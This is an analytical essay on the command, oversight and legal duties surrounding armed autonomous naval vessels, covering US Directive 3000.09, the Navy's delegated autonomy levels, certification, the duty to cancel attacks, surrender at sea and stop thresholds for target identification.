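In the United States, Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, gives senior officials a formal say over autonomous weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023.

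Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, explains the procedure. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons go through testing and evaluation to establish that they work as intended and rarely fail. Some autonomous weapons also need two further reviews by senior Defense Department officials:

- The earlier review comes after research, prototyping and initial experiments, when the weapon is about to enter formal development.
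- The later review comes before forces use the weapon in the field.

In both reviews, officials follow a checklist based on existing rules. For instance, they ask whether forces can use the weapon in compliance with the laws of war, and a weapon that fails this check can't proceed. Engineers may build and test prototypes without either review.

Non-lethal systems are exempt from the senior reviews, and so are autonomous systems that protect bases and ships from attack. The second exemption covers the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American warships against missiles and aircraft since 1980. It might well cover an uncrewed vessel whose only autonomous weapon defended the vessel itself. A vessel that hunted enemy warships would probably need the reviews, although Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need".

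These reviews can take from captains the decision about who is fit to release weapons, which captains make about their own officers. If software does the warfare officer's job, the people who test and approve it decide whether it is fit to do so. A senior reviewer then decides once, for every vessel of the type, what each captain used to decide about a person they knew. Officials approve a type of weapon rather than an attack, and captains never decided which missiles the navy would buy, but this is probably the clearest case of a specific power passing from the ship to the top of the Pentagon.

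It is less clear whether officials have used the power much. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement implying that no programme had yet had to undergo the senior review, either because none was both autonomous and lethal enough to trigger it or because each had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop noted in June 2026 that the Pentagon had since disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Congress has tried to find out more about the waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation, deals with notification of waivers under the directive.

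In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, which was last updated in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days to produce a version that would "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, which quoted the order. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

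The definitions were also in dispute that summer. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured updating the existing ones over starting again. The 90 days ended in early September 2026, so the two senior reviews may no longer exist in their 2023 form.

The order shows how much the shift of decisions to senior officials depends on policy. If the Pentagon dropped the senior reviews, lower-level officials in the Navy or a programme office would decide whether to field a weapon, even though the vessel would be just as autonomous. Autonomy gives governments a reason to require senior approval, but they can decide that the reason isn't good enough.

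### What is left at the moment of contact

Pentagon officials often say that a human is always in the loop, and one repeated it to Bloomberg in June 2026. Horowitz points out that the 2023 directive does not require this. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before the weapon is launched. He thinks people confuse authorising an operation, which a human always does, with overseeing each shot, which nobody needs to do.

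His examples show how autonomy can remove the operator's decision and leave only the commander's. With the Phalanx, a commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to handle. With a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target and can't be recalled, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. In his harder case, a commander sends autonomous aircraft into a war zone to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft fire when they identify some, without an operator deciding.

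An armed vessel on patrol would resemble those aircraft. The commander authorised the use of force in all three cases, so has gained no new power, but now makes the only human decision. Senior officers can therefore end up making a larger share of the human decisions without taking over any of the captain's. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that authority passes from captains to admirals, because it requires less evidence.

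On the frigate, the captain chose to attack a particular boat at a particular moment. With an autonomous vessel, nobody makes that choice, not even the commander, and that part of the captain's discretion goes into software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, observes that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

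How much discretion this involves depends on where the vessel is. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against warships, missiles and radars, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. If every ship in an area is an enemy warship, a captain would have had little to judge in choosing targets, but would still have had to judge when to stop. The ICRC is worried because states are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and against what. As those limits loosen, software handles more of the cases that used to need an officer.

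The premise that the machine does everything that remains to be done at the moment of contact looks too strong for now, at least for American forces. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

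A person monitoring the vessel could still stop an attack, much as a captain can veto a warfare officer's decision, and would not need to be senior. Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement, so that commanders at different levels know how they may use lethal autonomous weapons. Until it does, an admiral ashore could keep the veto or give it to a lieutenant on the nearest ship.

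## Can autonomy leave more authority at lower levels?

A navy that expects an enemy to jam its radio links must either delegate the decision to attack to someone or something near the fight, or accept that its uncrewed vessels will stop fighting whenever they lose contact. The case for centralisation depends on senior commanders being able to do the missing captain's work from a distance or in advance. The opposing case is that a serious war would cut the links they need and quickly make their advance instructions outdated.

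### Why headquarters might have to let go

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's most senior officer, told a conference in San Diego in February 2026 that "communications will be disrupted". Janes (2026) reports that he expects an enemy to attack space and computer networks and try to "isolate our forces". In October, according to Shephard, he added that what uncrewed systems had done in Ukraine would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

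Distance hardly delays an order, since a radio signal covers 5,000 nautical miles in about three hundredths of a second. But long-range messages usually pass through satellites or other relays, which an enemy can jam or destroy. A vessel that transmits also helps the enemy find it, so it may have to stay silent even when the link works.

Suppose these problems delay headquarters' approval by 20 minutes. An enemy boat moving at 30 knots covers ten nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square nautical miles. After two hours, the area is about 11,300 square nautical miles. If the uncrewed vessel has followed the boat throughout, it still has the boat's position and has detected any fishing boats that have come near, but headquarters has none of this information. This is probably the best argument for deciding close to the fight.

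*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay that draws mainly on the war in Ukraine, goes further and predicts that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." This is plausible for missile defence, where seconds matter, but much less so for an all-night hunt for a ship. A commander can also approve attacks before the fight begins.

Mission command leaves the method to subordinates. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed it in the nineteenth century mainly because distances and speeds had become too great for anyone to command a battle centrally. Jamming could also prevent anyone from commanding a modern fleet centrally.

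Senior officers don't always delegate willingly, though. Admiral Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War, complained that it was almost standard practice for admirals to tell subordinates "how" as well as "what" to do. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Command and Control* opens with his complaint.

When jamming cuts an autonomous vessel's satellite link to headquarters, a short radio link to the commodore's destroyer may still work. The commodore or one of the destroyer's officers would then be the natural person to decide. The case for leaving the decision to software is much stronger when the vessel can't reach any friendly ship. "Lower levels" can therefore mean junior officers or machines, and evidence that a navy trusts its junior officers doesn't show that it trusts its software.

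### The Enhanced Mission Command Framework

In the US Navy's Fighting Instructions, a strategy document issued on 9 February 2026, Caudle calls on commanders to send smaller forces instead of aircraft carriers to some places (Military Times, *Sailors need to see themselves in fabric of new warfighting instructions*, 2026). That would spread the fleet more thinly and leave more junior commanders on their own.

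The Fighting Instructions include an Enhanced Mission Command Framework, which gives each unit a Delegated Autonomy Level (DAL), or how much it may decide without asking. The levels run from conditional execution to full tactical autonomy. Commanders assign them by mission area, based on the tactical situation they expect and the risk they will accept, so a unit may have more freedom in one area than in another. The same scale applies to everything from a single drone to a carrier group.

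Caudle had described the framework more briefly in *C-NOte #4*, a message to the U.S. Navy fleet. He called it a "governance construct" that matches a unit's level to its "demonstrated situational competency", meaning that a unit gets more freedom in the kinds of situations it has shown it can handle.

A single scale is convenient for a commander whose force mixes crews and machines, but the same level can mean different things for each. A captain with permission to attack may still hold back because the target is behaving oddly, or because sinking it would achieve nothing. For software, the same permission is almost an order, because the software will normally attack every contact that satisfies its rules unless somebody has programmed a reason to refrain.

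The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* makes the general point that how a military defines autonomy determines how it assigns responsibility and organises oversight. A commander who reads "full tactical autonomy" as the kind given to a trusted captain could easily give a machine more freedom than intended.

### One vessel with two levels

In an invented example, the commodore escorting the tankers has an uncrewed vessel instead of the frigate and sends it sixty miles ahead. The vessel has full tactical autonomy for scouting inside a marked area, so its software may choose the course, decide which contacts to follow, and switch the radar on or off.

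The autonomous vessel has only conditional execution for striking, which here means it may fire at an enemy missile boat if two independent sensors agree on the boat's type, no neutral vessel is within five miles, and an officer on the destroyer has approved the target.

The enemy jams the link at three in the morning. Soon after, the vessel detects a fast boat, follows it without human approval, and classifies it as an enemy. The sensor readings agree and there is no neutral vessel nearby, but no officer can approve the target, so the vessel holds fire. If the boat attacks the tankers, people could die because of the commodore's caution.

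If the commodore had expected the jamming and known that merchant ships had left the area, it could have been reasonable to drop the approval requirement before the vessel sailed. The vessel would then have fired, using the same sensors and software.

On this night, decisions about scouting have moved down to the vessel while decisions about striking have stayed in the destroyer, so asking whether the vessel has more authority overall than the frigate's captain had is misleading. When the link works, an officer who approves a strike relies on the vessel's report, and the software has already chosen which boat to follow and how to classify it. A high level of autonomy in scouting therefore gives the software some influence over attacks, even though the low level in striking seems to reserve those decisions for a person.

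### Who sets the level, and who can withdraw it

The word "delegated" implies that a superior grants the level, but Caudle's message to the fleet does not specify which superior, or who may withdraw it. If a superior can both grant and withdraw it, execution moves down the chain of command but the superior still controls the limits.

According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, delegating execution alone would hardly count as mission command. NATO defines mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution, and the article warns that people often read this as delegating only execution. That reading makes the idea nearly meaningless, because even Russian commanders, whose system is rigid and centralised, leave execution to subordinates. In the original Prussian form, superiors set only the intent, and subordinates decided as much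 as possible for themselves.

The objection is fair, but it matters which superior sets the limits. If the commodore sets them the evening before, with recent information about the area, much more authority stays at sea than if officials in Washington set them a year earlier. The framework could therefore decentralise a good deal of authority even if no machine ever changed its own level.

However, a commodore who chooses the level may have to do so within rules written ashore. In September 2026 the Navy set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia. According to *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026), the center will help write strict guidelines for how commanders plan missions and set the limits within which autonomous systems operate. The guidelines will matter most when an enemy has disrupted communications.

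The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* expects a commander to decide how much authority to give autonomous systems largely according to the risk, while remaining responsible for the whole mission. A commodore who will answer for a machine's mistakes has another good reason to give it a low level of authority, even if the framework permits a high one.

While the link works, the superior can lower the level with little more than a message. Once the link fails, which is the situation that justified a high level, the superior can't lower it. The commodore could make the permission expire or add other written stop conditions, but would have to think of them beforehand. A captain who lost contact, by contrast, could decide alone that the orders no longer fitted the situation.

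The captain's judgement is part of what makes mission command work. John Boyd, the American colonel who devised the OODA loop, compared the German version to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave wide freedom over how to do it. A machine can't agree to anything, though this wouldn't matter if it reliably served the intent. But it is hard to tell a machine what the intent is. Captain Bill Shafley complains in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent* that naval statements of intent are so full of jargon that officers can seldom understand them, let alone act on them.

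Software would need a more exact statement of the commander's intent than a human subordinate does. But the more exactly a commander spells out what to do in each case, the more the statement resembles the detailed orders that mission command was supposed to replace. More capable software might work from a looser statement, but the commander would then have to trust its interpretation.

*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), written by a US Air Force major, is more optimistic. It argues that mission command is a good guide to using such weapons because it keeps the commander as the ultimate decision-maker and puts trust at the centre. But if the commander makes the final decisions, this is much more an argument for using the machine carefully than for giving it authority.

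### How a machine could show that it is competent

If freedom depends on demonstrated competence, somebody has to decide what counts as a demonstration. The Navy's public description of the framework leaves this out.

Crews have an established route to certification. A carrier strike group trains for months and passes a large exercise before it deploys. Caudle's smaller forces don't fit this system well, even when their ships are crewed. In *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he said that these forces fall outside the Navy's usual certification bodies and that he still had to adapt the process.

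The new centre in Virginia will do part of this work for machines. It will test them at sea, against simulated threats and with poor communications, and the Navy will retire those that fail. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center* adds that the centre will develop a framework for certifying new platforms. Neither account gives a pass mark or explains how a test result would translate into a DAL.

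The number of trials needed could be a serious obstacle. Suppose a vessel meets a neutral ship in 50 realistic trials and correctly holds fire every time. At the usual 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be almost 6%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 trials without a mistake. Those trials would support a high level only in similar conditions, because competence in open water off California is weak evidence of competence in a crowded strait. A software update could also make some of the results obsolete.

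One advantage of machines is that a navy can copy tested software to every vessel of the same type, whereas a ship's crew changes every few years and has to train again. Copying would also spread any fault that the tests had missed.

CNAS (2025) suggests that the Pentagon explore behavioural standards for autonomous systems, similar to the procedures that human operators learn. They could cover how machines keep out of each other's way when they move and fire. The standards would give testers something definite to check. However, CNAS proposes them to help different systems work together, which is easier to specify than good judgement about a target.

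Commanders may give systems more freedom as they get used to them, whether or not the systems' performance justifies it. Michael describes a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald of American troops who help direct air strikes. The troops considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. This is only modest evidence about autonomous ships, because the survey was small and concerned aircraft.

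### Lieutenants in command

The Navy has already put junior officers in charge of uncrewed boats. On 22 January 2026, three lieutenants, Konstantine Glaros, Sarah Weinstein and Joseph Gruber, took command of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31, 32 and 33 near San Diego. They report to Commander Sophia Haberman, who leads their squadron (Alfaro, 2026, *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command*). A lieutenant is two ranks below a commander, the usual rank for the captain of an American destroyer.

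Lieutenants have led more than one of these divisions. DVIDS's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony* reports that Lieutenant Miles Graham had led Division 11, in another squadron, since January 2025 and handed it to another lieutenant. In May 2026, Lieutenant Cyrus Eradi took over Division 12.

The number of vessels may explain part of this. An officer who oversees their development told Fletcher (*US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, 2026) that the Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds during 2025. It could hardly find a senior officer for each boat. But one lieutenant may be in charge of many boats, so fewer people, of lower rank, could make the decisions than when each ship had a captain.

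These appointments are good evidence that the Navy trusts lieutenants to run uncrewed units, but weak evidence that lieutenants can order attacks. Their job, according to DVIDS's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony* (2026), includes developing tactics and procedures for using uncrewed vessels with the rest of the surface fleet. The three divisions near San Diego belong to a force that mans, trains and equips ships for fleet commanders, who may then put someone else in charge of the fighting. The strike on Bandar Abbas, which CENTCOM ran directly, shows that preparing vessels and commanding them in combat can be quite separate jobs.

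### A single commander for robotic systems

Caudle has also floated an idea that points the other way: a single commander for the uncrewed systems that the Navy now organises separately under water, in the air and elsewhere (Breaking Defense, *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push*, 2026). This officer would know how to combine them to achieve what a strike group commander wanted.

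Caudle can imagine the post starting on a strike group's staff, beside the commanders for air defence, combat at sea and other kinds of warfare. But he also called it "almost a joint task force commander just for these systems alone", which sounds much more senior. He added that "we're not there yet".

Either version would probably put a new commander above the lieutenants who run the boats. A commander on a strike group's staff would still be at sea near the fight, and could gain authority from both the lieutenants below and fleet headquarters above. A separate task force might instead take control of the boats away from the strike group.

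In March, Caudle told the CSIS audience that the Navy works best with the "standard model", in which a commander has an immediate superior and a place in the ordinary structure of the fleet. The new uncrewed squadrons follow this model. The centre in Virginia will not take command of existing uncrewed units, so local experiments can continue, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*. The Navy seems to be centralising how it buys and tests these systems faster than how it commands them.

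### Better data helps both sides of the argument

AI could strengthen mission command by giving junior officers some of the analysis that once required a headquarters. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* presents an optimistic account in which small units would have sensors and software that interpret the situation on the spot. These units could then act faster than the enemy and still serve their superior's aim, even after losing contact with headquarters.

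This argument fits an officer with a squadron of boats better than an uncrewed vessel on its own. AI can help a lieutenant use initiative, but an uncrewed vessel has no junior leader aboard to help.

However, the same technology also gives senior leaders a better view. The article concedes that a seemingly "omniscient" picture may tempt them to micromanage every tactical action. It cites the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools can slow subordinates down or discourage their initiative. It concludes that the result depends mostly on a military's habits, and that commanders should tighten or loosen control as a fight develops. This is sensible, but the article offers a conceptual model and doesn't compare units with and without such tools.

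Superiors can interfere only while the communications link works, but the case for delegation is strongest when the link is broken. A navy could therefore keep tight control on a tense peacetime patrol and lose it within hours of a war starting. Officers who had asked permission for every shot would then have little practice in deciding alone, and their superiors would have little evidence for trusting a vessel with a high level of autonomy for striking.

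## What must be reconsidered once an attack is under way?

A commander authorises an attack based on the facts known at the time. Before the weapon arrives, the target may pass behind an island and a different ship may come out, a ferry may leave harbour, or the two governments may agree on a ceasefire. Reevaluation is supposed to catch all of these changes, but whoever is best placed to notice one may have no way of knowing about the others.

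Splitting reevaluation into three questions makes it easier to see who could notice what:

- Is this still the authorised target?
- Is the attack still lawful?
- Is the attack still wanted, given the wider operation?

A "no" to any of the three questions is enough to stop the attack. The captain of the crewed frigate could answer all three within a minute or two by looking at the radar picture, talking to the warfare officer and calling the commodore. When the vessel has no captain aboard, the answers are in different places.

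### Who has the information

The vessel's own sensors are usually the best source on whether it is still pursuing the authorised target, because they are closest and have the most recent information. If the software loses the target for ten minutes in heavy traffic, it has to work out which of the echoes it finds afterwards is the same ship. It can compare size, speed, radar signals and engine noise, all of which machines measure well.

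Measurements don't always establish whether a contact is an enemy ship. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) point out in *When Robots Rule the Waves* that knowing a warship's class is not enough if a neutral navy owns the same class. Somebody then has to infer the ship's nationality from its past movements and behaviour, and headquarters may have more information about those than the autonomous vessel has. Sparrow, a philosopher, and Lucas, who taught at the US Naval Academy, take opposite sides on the ethics of autonomous weapons, so the difficulties they agree on deserve some weight.

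Whether an attack under way is still lawful depends mostly on the rule of proportionality, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. A camera can count the fishing boats near a target, but the number of people aboard them is much harder to determine. Somebody must then weigh those lives against the value of sinking the target, which no sensor measures because it depends on what the target was about to do and how the rest of the campaign is going.

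Normally only people at headquarters know whether the attack is still wanted. An aircraft may already have crippled the target, or the commander may want the weapon for a more dangerous ship that has left port. Diplomats may be an hour away from a ceasefire. In each case the target looks the same as before, and sinking it may still be lawful.

The three questions overlap. Sparrow and Lucas imagine an attack on a large body of enemy troops who pose no immediate threat and whose government has already agreed to surrender the next day. They consider the attack disproportionate, although they accept that the legal rule usually counts only harm to civilians. If civilians were nearby, news of the surrender could also make the attack unlawful, because the military advantage would have almost vanished while the expected civilian deaths stayed the same. Staff ashore could then know that the attack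 had become unlawful, while a vessel with perfect sensors would detect no change.

Jamming therefore makes some of the three questions harder to answer than others. A vessel that has lost its link can still check the target's identity and see some of the people at risk, but it can't learn that its commander has changed the plan. If it hears nothing from headquarters, it can't tell whether nobody objects or an objection failed to arrive.

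American policy dealt with part of this problem in 2012. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that under the first version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that could not complete an engagement as its operators intended had to end the engagement or seek human input before continuing. This works if the weapon has lost its target, but much less well if the operators' intentions have changed and the new ones have not reached the weapon, which will go on correctly carrying out the old ones.

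### The duty to cancel or suspend

The law deals mainly with the first two questions. The clearest rule is in Article 57(2)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that any of these is true:

- the target is not a military objective;
- the target has special protection, as a hospital ship does;
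- the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suspending an attack lets the attacker reassess the situation and perhaps resume. An uncrewed boat can slow down or circle in the meantime, but most missiles can't delay their strike.

Article 57 places the duties to verify a target and choose a suitable weapon on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must cancel it. On a crewed ship this hardly matters, because the captain plainly has to act. With an uncrewed vessel, it is uncertain who must act, who would be liable for failing to stop the attack, and whether a fact has "become apparent" when only software has registered it.

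The article also does not bind every state or apply in full everywhere at sea. The ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) reports that 169 states had accepted the treaty by April 2010. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it. Even for states that have ratified it, Article 49(3) limits the treaty's rules on attacks largely to fighting that may affect civilians on land, including all attacks from the sea on land targets. A sea-drone strike on a naval base like the one at Bandar Abbas would therefore fall under the duty to cancel if the attacker had ratified the treaty. An attack on a missile boat far from the coast would instead fall under Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in line with the existing law of naval warfare.

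That existing law probably leads to much the same result. Mallison and Mallison hold that the law of naval targeting itself requires attackers to take all reasonable precautions to hit only military objectives and to spare non-combatants as far as possible. An officer who could have turned a missile away from a ferry but did not would struggle to claim that he had taken such precautions. A state outside the treaty would have more room to argue about borderline cases.

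Naval officers usually find these rules in manuals, the best known of which is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). Experts and officials from 24 countries worked on it, and it is not binding, as the ICRC notes. Paragraph 46 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the collateral harm would be excessive. It does not mention the discovery that the target itself is civilian, but continuing the attack would then break paragraph 41, which limits all attacks to military objectives. Unlike the treaty, the manual also places the duty to gather information about a target on those who "execute" an attack, which would include a remote operator who merely follows instructions.

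The San Remo Manual is more than thirty years old. Experts met in Sanremo in September 2025 to begin a new phase of a project to update it, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*. An article in Defense One (2023) criticizes the manual for containing "progressive statements" that go beyond what states do, and says its drafters did not foresee autonomous warships.

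The article promotes a rival, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which is intended to restate only existing law. The U.S. Naval War College published a second edition in 2025, and James Kraska, who helped write the manual, describes the changes in *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The manual allows for differences between states that have joined the 1977 treaty and those that have not, and the new edition clarifies that proportionality works differently at sea than on land. A commander therefore can't assume that a duty written for land warfare applies unchanged to a ship, and software designed around one navy's obligations may not satisfy an ally's.

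In one respect, the law of naval warfare was easier to turn into software than the law on land. It largely predates the civilian protections that states agreed after 1945, and it classifies vessels instead of people, according to *The Principle of Proportionality in Maritime Armed Conflict* (2020). An enemy warship is a target regardless of who is aboard, but the classification is no longer that simple once the crew surrender or abandon ship.

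### Surrender and shipwreck

Article 41 of the 1977 treaty prohibits attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight, as long as that person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. The restriction in Article 49(3) does not apply to this article, which is in a different part of the treaty from the rules on attacks. Article 41 protects anyone the attacker recognises, or "should" recognise, as out of the fight. A navy therefore could not excuse such an attack on the ground that its vessel had no means of recognising these people.

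The San Remo Manual exempts surrendered vessels, life rafts and lifeboats from attack. According to the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025), the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which nearly every state has ratified, protects shipwrecked members of the armed forces and merchant crews, and a 1977 treaty extended this protection to civilians.

A ship traditionally surrenders by lowering its flag. The captain of the Confederate ship *Alabama* did this off Cherbourg in June 1864, and by his account the USS *Kearsarge* kept firing from only 400 yards away. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Striking the Flag* relies on the losing captain's report, which still suggests that people can miss or ignore the signal even at close range. A white flag was also an unclear signal. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries it was a request to pause and talk and did not mean surrender, as the Command's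 *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare* explains.

Recognizing a surrender is harder with sensors than it was for the *Kearsarge*'s crew. Radar measures a ship's position and speed, and lowering a flag changes neither. A camera might detect the lowered flag, unless smoke or darkness hides it. The surrendering crew might announce their surrender by radio, but the attacker may be jamming the frequency.

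A ship surrenders largely by ceasing actions such as firing and manoeuvring. A ship that has stopped doing these things may have surrendered, but a hit may have stopped its engines, or its captain may be waiting for a better shot. An officer who has served in warships can imagine what the people aboard are likely to be thinking. Software would have to learn from examples to distinguish these cases, and there are probably very few recordings of modern warships surrendering.

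Enemies may also pretend to surrender. The 1977 treaty bans doing so in order to kill or capture an opponent, but the trick would be tempting against a vessel that stopped attacking whenever an enemy ship lowered its flag. Software that ignored doubtful signs of surrender would be harder to fool but more likely to kill people who had given up.

Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that autonomous weapons could detect. Sensors could then recognise a surrender, provided that the enemies had agreed on the signal beforehand and the beacon survived the damage. The beacon would not help a listing ship with no power. Sparrow and Lucas argue that such a ship may no longer be a morally acceptable target, even if it has not surrendered and the law still permits an attack. They want no one to use autonomous weapons until the weapons can recognise this at least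 as well as people do.

Officers on a crewed warship who are in doubt about another ship can order it to stop or steer a certain course, and they can send a boarding party. The San Remo Manual relies on these measures when it protects fishing boats and other exempt vessels only if they obey orders to stop and submit to inspection when required. An uncrewed vessel could broadcast an order, but it would have no one aboard to carry out an inspection.

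The first hit can also change the law that applies to the next. Suppose a missile damages an enemy warship and half its crew jump into the sea while the other half keep firing. The ship is still a lawful target, but the San Remo Manual defines collateral casualties to include "other protected persons" as well as civilians, which would cover the sailors in the water. Somebody therefore has to weigh those sailors' lives before a second shot, even though they were lawful targets a few minutes earlier. An autonomous vessel that checks only whether the enemy ship can still fight will omit this assessment.

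Navies also have a duty to rescue survivors after an engagement where possible. Nobody expects this of a cruise missile, but Sparrow and Lucas think that a large armed USV is different, and that it might at least drop life rafts or a locator beacon. A crewed ship may refuse to help if doing so would endanger the people aboard, but that exception doesn't apply to an uncrewed ship. Navies can reply that losing the vessel might endanger friendly crews who depend on it, but Sparrow and Lucas expect them to have trouble persuading other countries to put a machine's safety ahead of drowning sailors.

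### Does it matter whether the boat is a weapon?

If a ship surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, Sparrow and Lucas call its destruction a tragedy, not a crime. A warship that opens fire on an enemy that has clearly surrendered commits a war crime. An uncrewed boat could be classed as a weapon, like the torpedo, or as a vessel, like the warship. If it is a weapon, the officer who sends it needs only to believe at launch that the target is legitimate, but a vessel must be able to notice, before attacking, that the target has surrendered.

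The manuals do not settle which uncrewed boats count as warships. The San Remo Manual defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The new Newport edition, according to Kraska, accepts that the officer and crew of an autonomous vessel may be ashore or on another ship, but it treats the remote-controlled explosive boats of Russia and Ukraine as weapons. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports that there was considerable opposition among the experts updating the San Remo Manual to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships.

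How much an attacker should reconsider, however, seems to depend much more on how long the attack lasts, and whether anyone can still stop it, than on what lawyers call the boat. An explosive boat that travels 1,000 nautical miles at 30 knots takes about 33 hours, far longer than any torpedo runs. Sparrow and Lucas concede that a delay of days between launch and attack might make them less confident that a "weapon" was discriminating enough to be ethical.

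### Thirteen minutes or four hours

Suppose a commander wants to attack an enemy ship 120 nautical miles away and can use either a missile that flies at 550 knots or an explosive boat that makes 30 knots. The missile takes about 13 minutes to cover that distance, during which a target moving at 20 knots travels about 4.4 nautical miles. The boat takes four hours, during which the target could travel 80 nautical miles. The table also gives the area in which the target could be by then and the number of civilian vessels in that area, assuming one per 500 square nautical miles.

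| | Missile at 550 knots | Boat at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Time to travel 120 nautical miles | about 13 minutes | 4 hours |
| Distance the target could move | 4.4 nautical miles | 80 nautical miles |
| Area where the target could be | about 60 square nautical miles | about 20,000 square nautical miles |
| Civilian vessels to expect in that area | 0.12 | 40 |

The boat takes 18 times as long as the missile to reach the target. The area where the target could be grows with the square of that time, so it is more than 300 times as large. The missile will usually find only one ship in its search area. Unless somebody has tracked the target throughout, the boat has to find it again among about 40 other vessels, which is close to repeating the whole identification.

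These assumptions are also fairly favorable to the boat. If the target sails directly away, the missile's flight lasts only about half a minute longer, but the boat gains ten miles an hour on it and needs 12 hours to catch up.

With the slower weapon, there is also more to reconsider on the other two questions. In 13 minutes a ferry far from the target will probably not come near it, and headquarters is unlikely to change its plans. In four hours a convoy of merchant ships could pass, the target's crew could abandon ship after another attack, or a ceasefire could begin.

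But a slow attack gives people and software more time to detect a change and act on it. A boat with a camera and a working link can turn round at any point, and it can be sent back for a closer look with little lost. The worst case is a slow weapon that nobody can stop and that does not check for changes itself, because it attacks on information that is hours old.

### Where to set the stop threshold

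Software that checks a target's identity has to turn new evidence into a decision to continue or stop. The usual method is Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability. Suppose the target was 95% likely to be hostile when the commander approved the attack, which is odds of 19 to 1. An hour later, the boat's camera picks up what looks like fishing gear on the target's deck. The software's designers have estimated that this observation is ten times as likely to come from a civilian ship as from a hostile one.

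Dividing the odds by ten, as the theorem requires, leaves 1.9 to 1. The probability that the target is hostile is now 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 66%. If the vessel must stop attacking when this probability falls below 90%, it must now end the attack.

This result is less objective than it looks. If the original estimate had been 99% instead of 95%, the same fishing gear would have lowered the probability only to about 91%, and the boat would have continued the attack. Software that wrongly treated two pictures of the same gear as independent evidence would reduce 95% to about 16%. The crew of a missile boat could also exploit the factor-of-ten estimate by piling nets on the deck.

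The law sets no numerical threshold for confidence that a target is hostile. At 66%, the target is still about twice as likely to be hostile as not, so it has hardly "become apparent" that it is civilian. A 90% threshold could therefore stop an attack that the duty to cancel, read on its own, might allow to continue. But an attacker must also verify targets, and continuing at 66% without checking again would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

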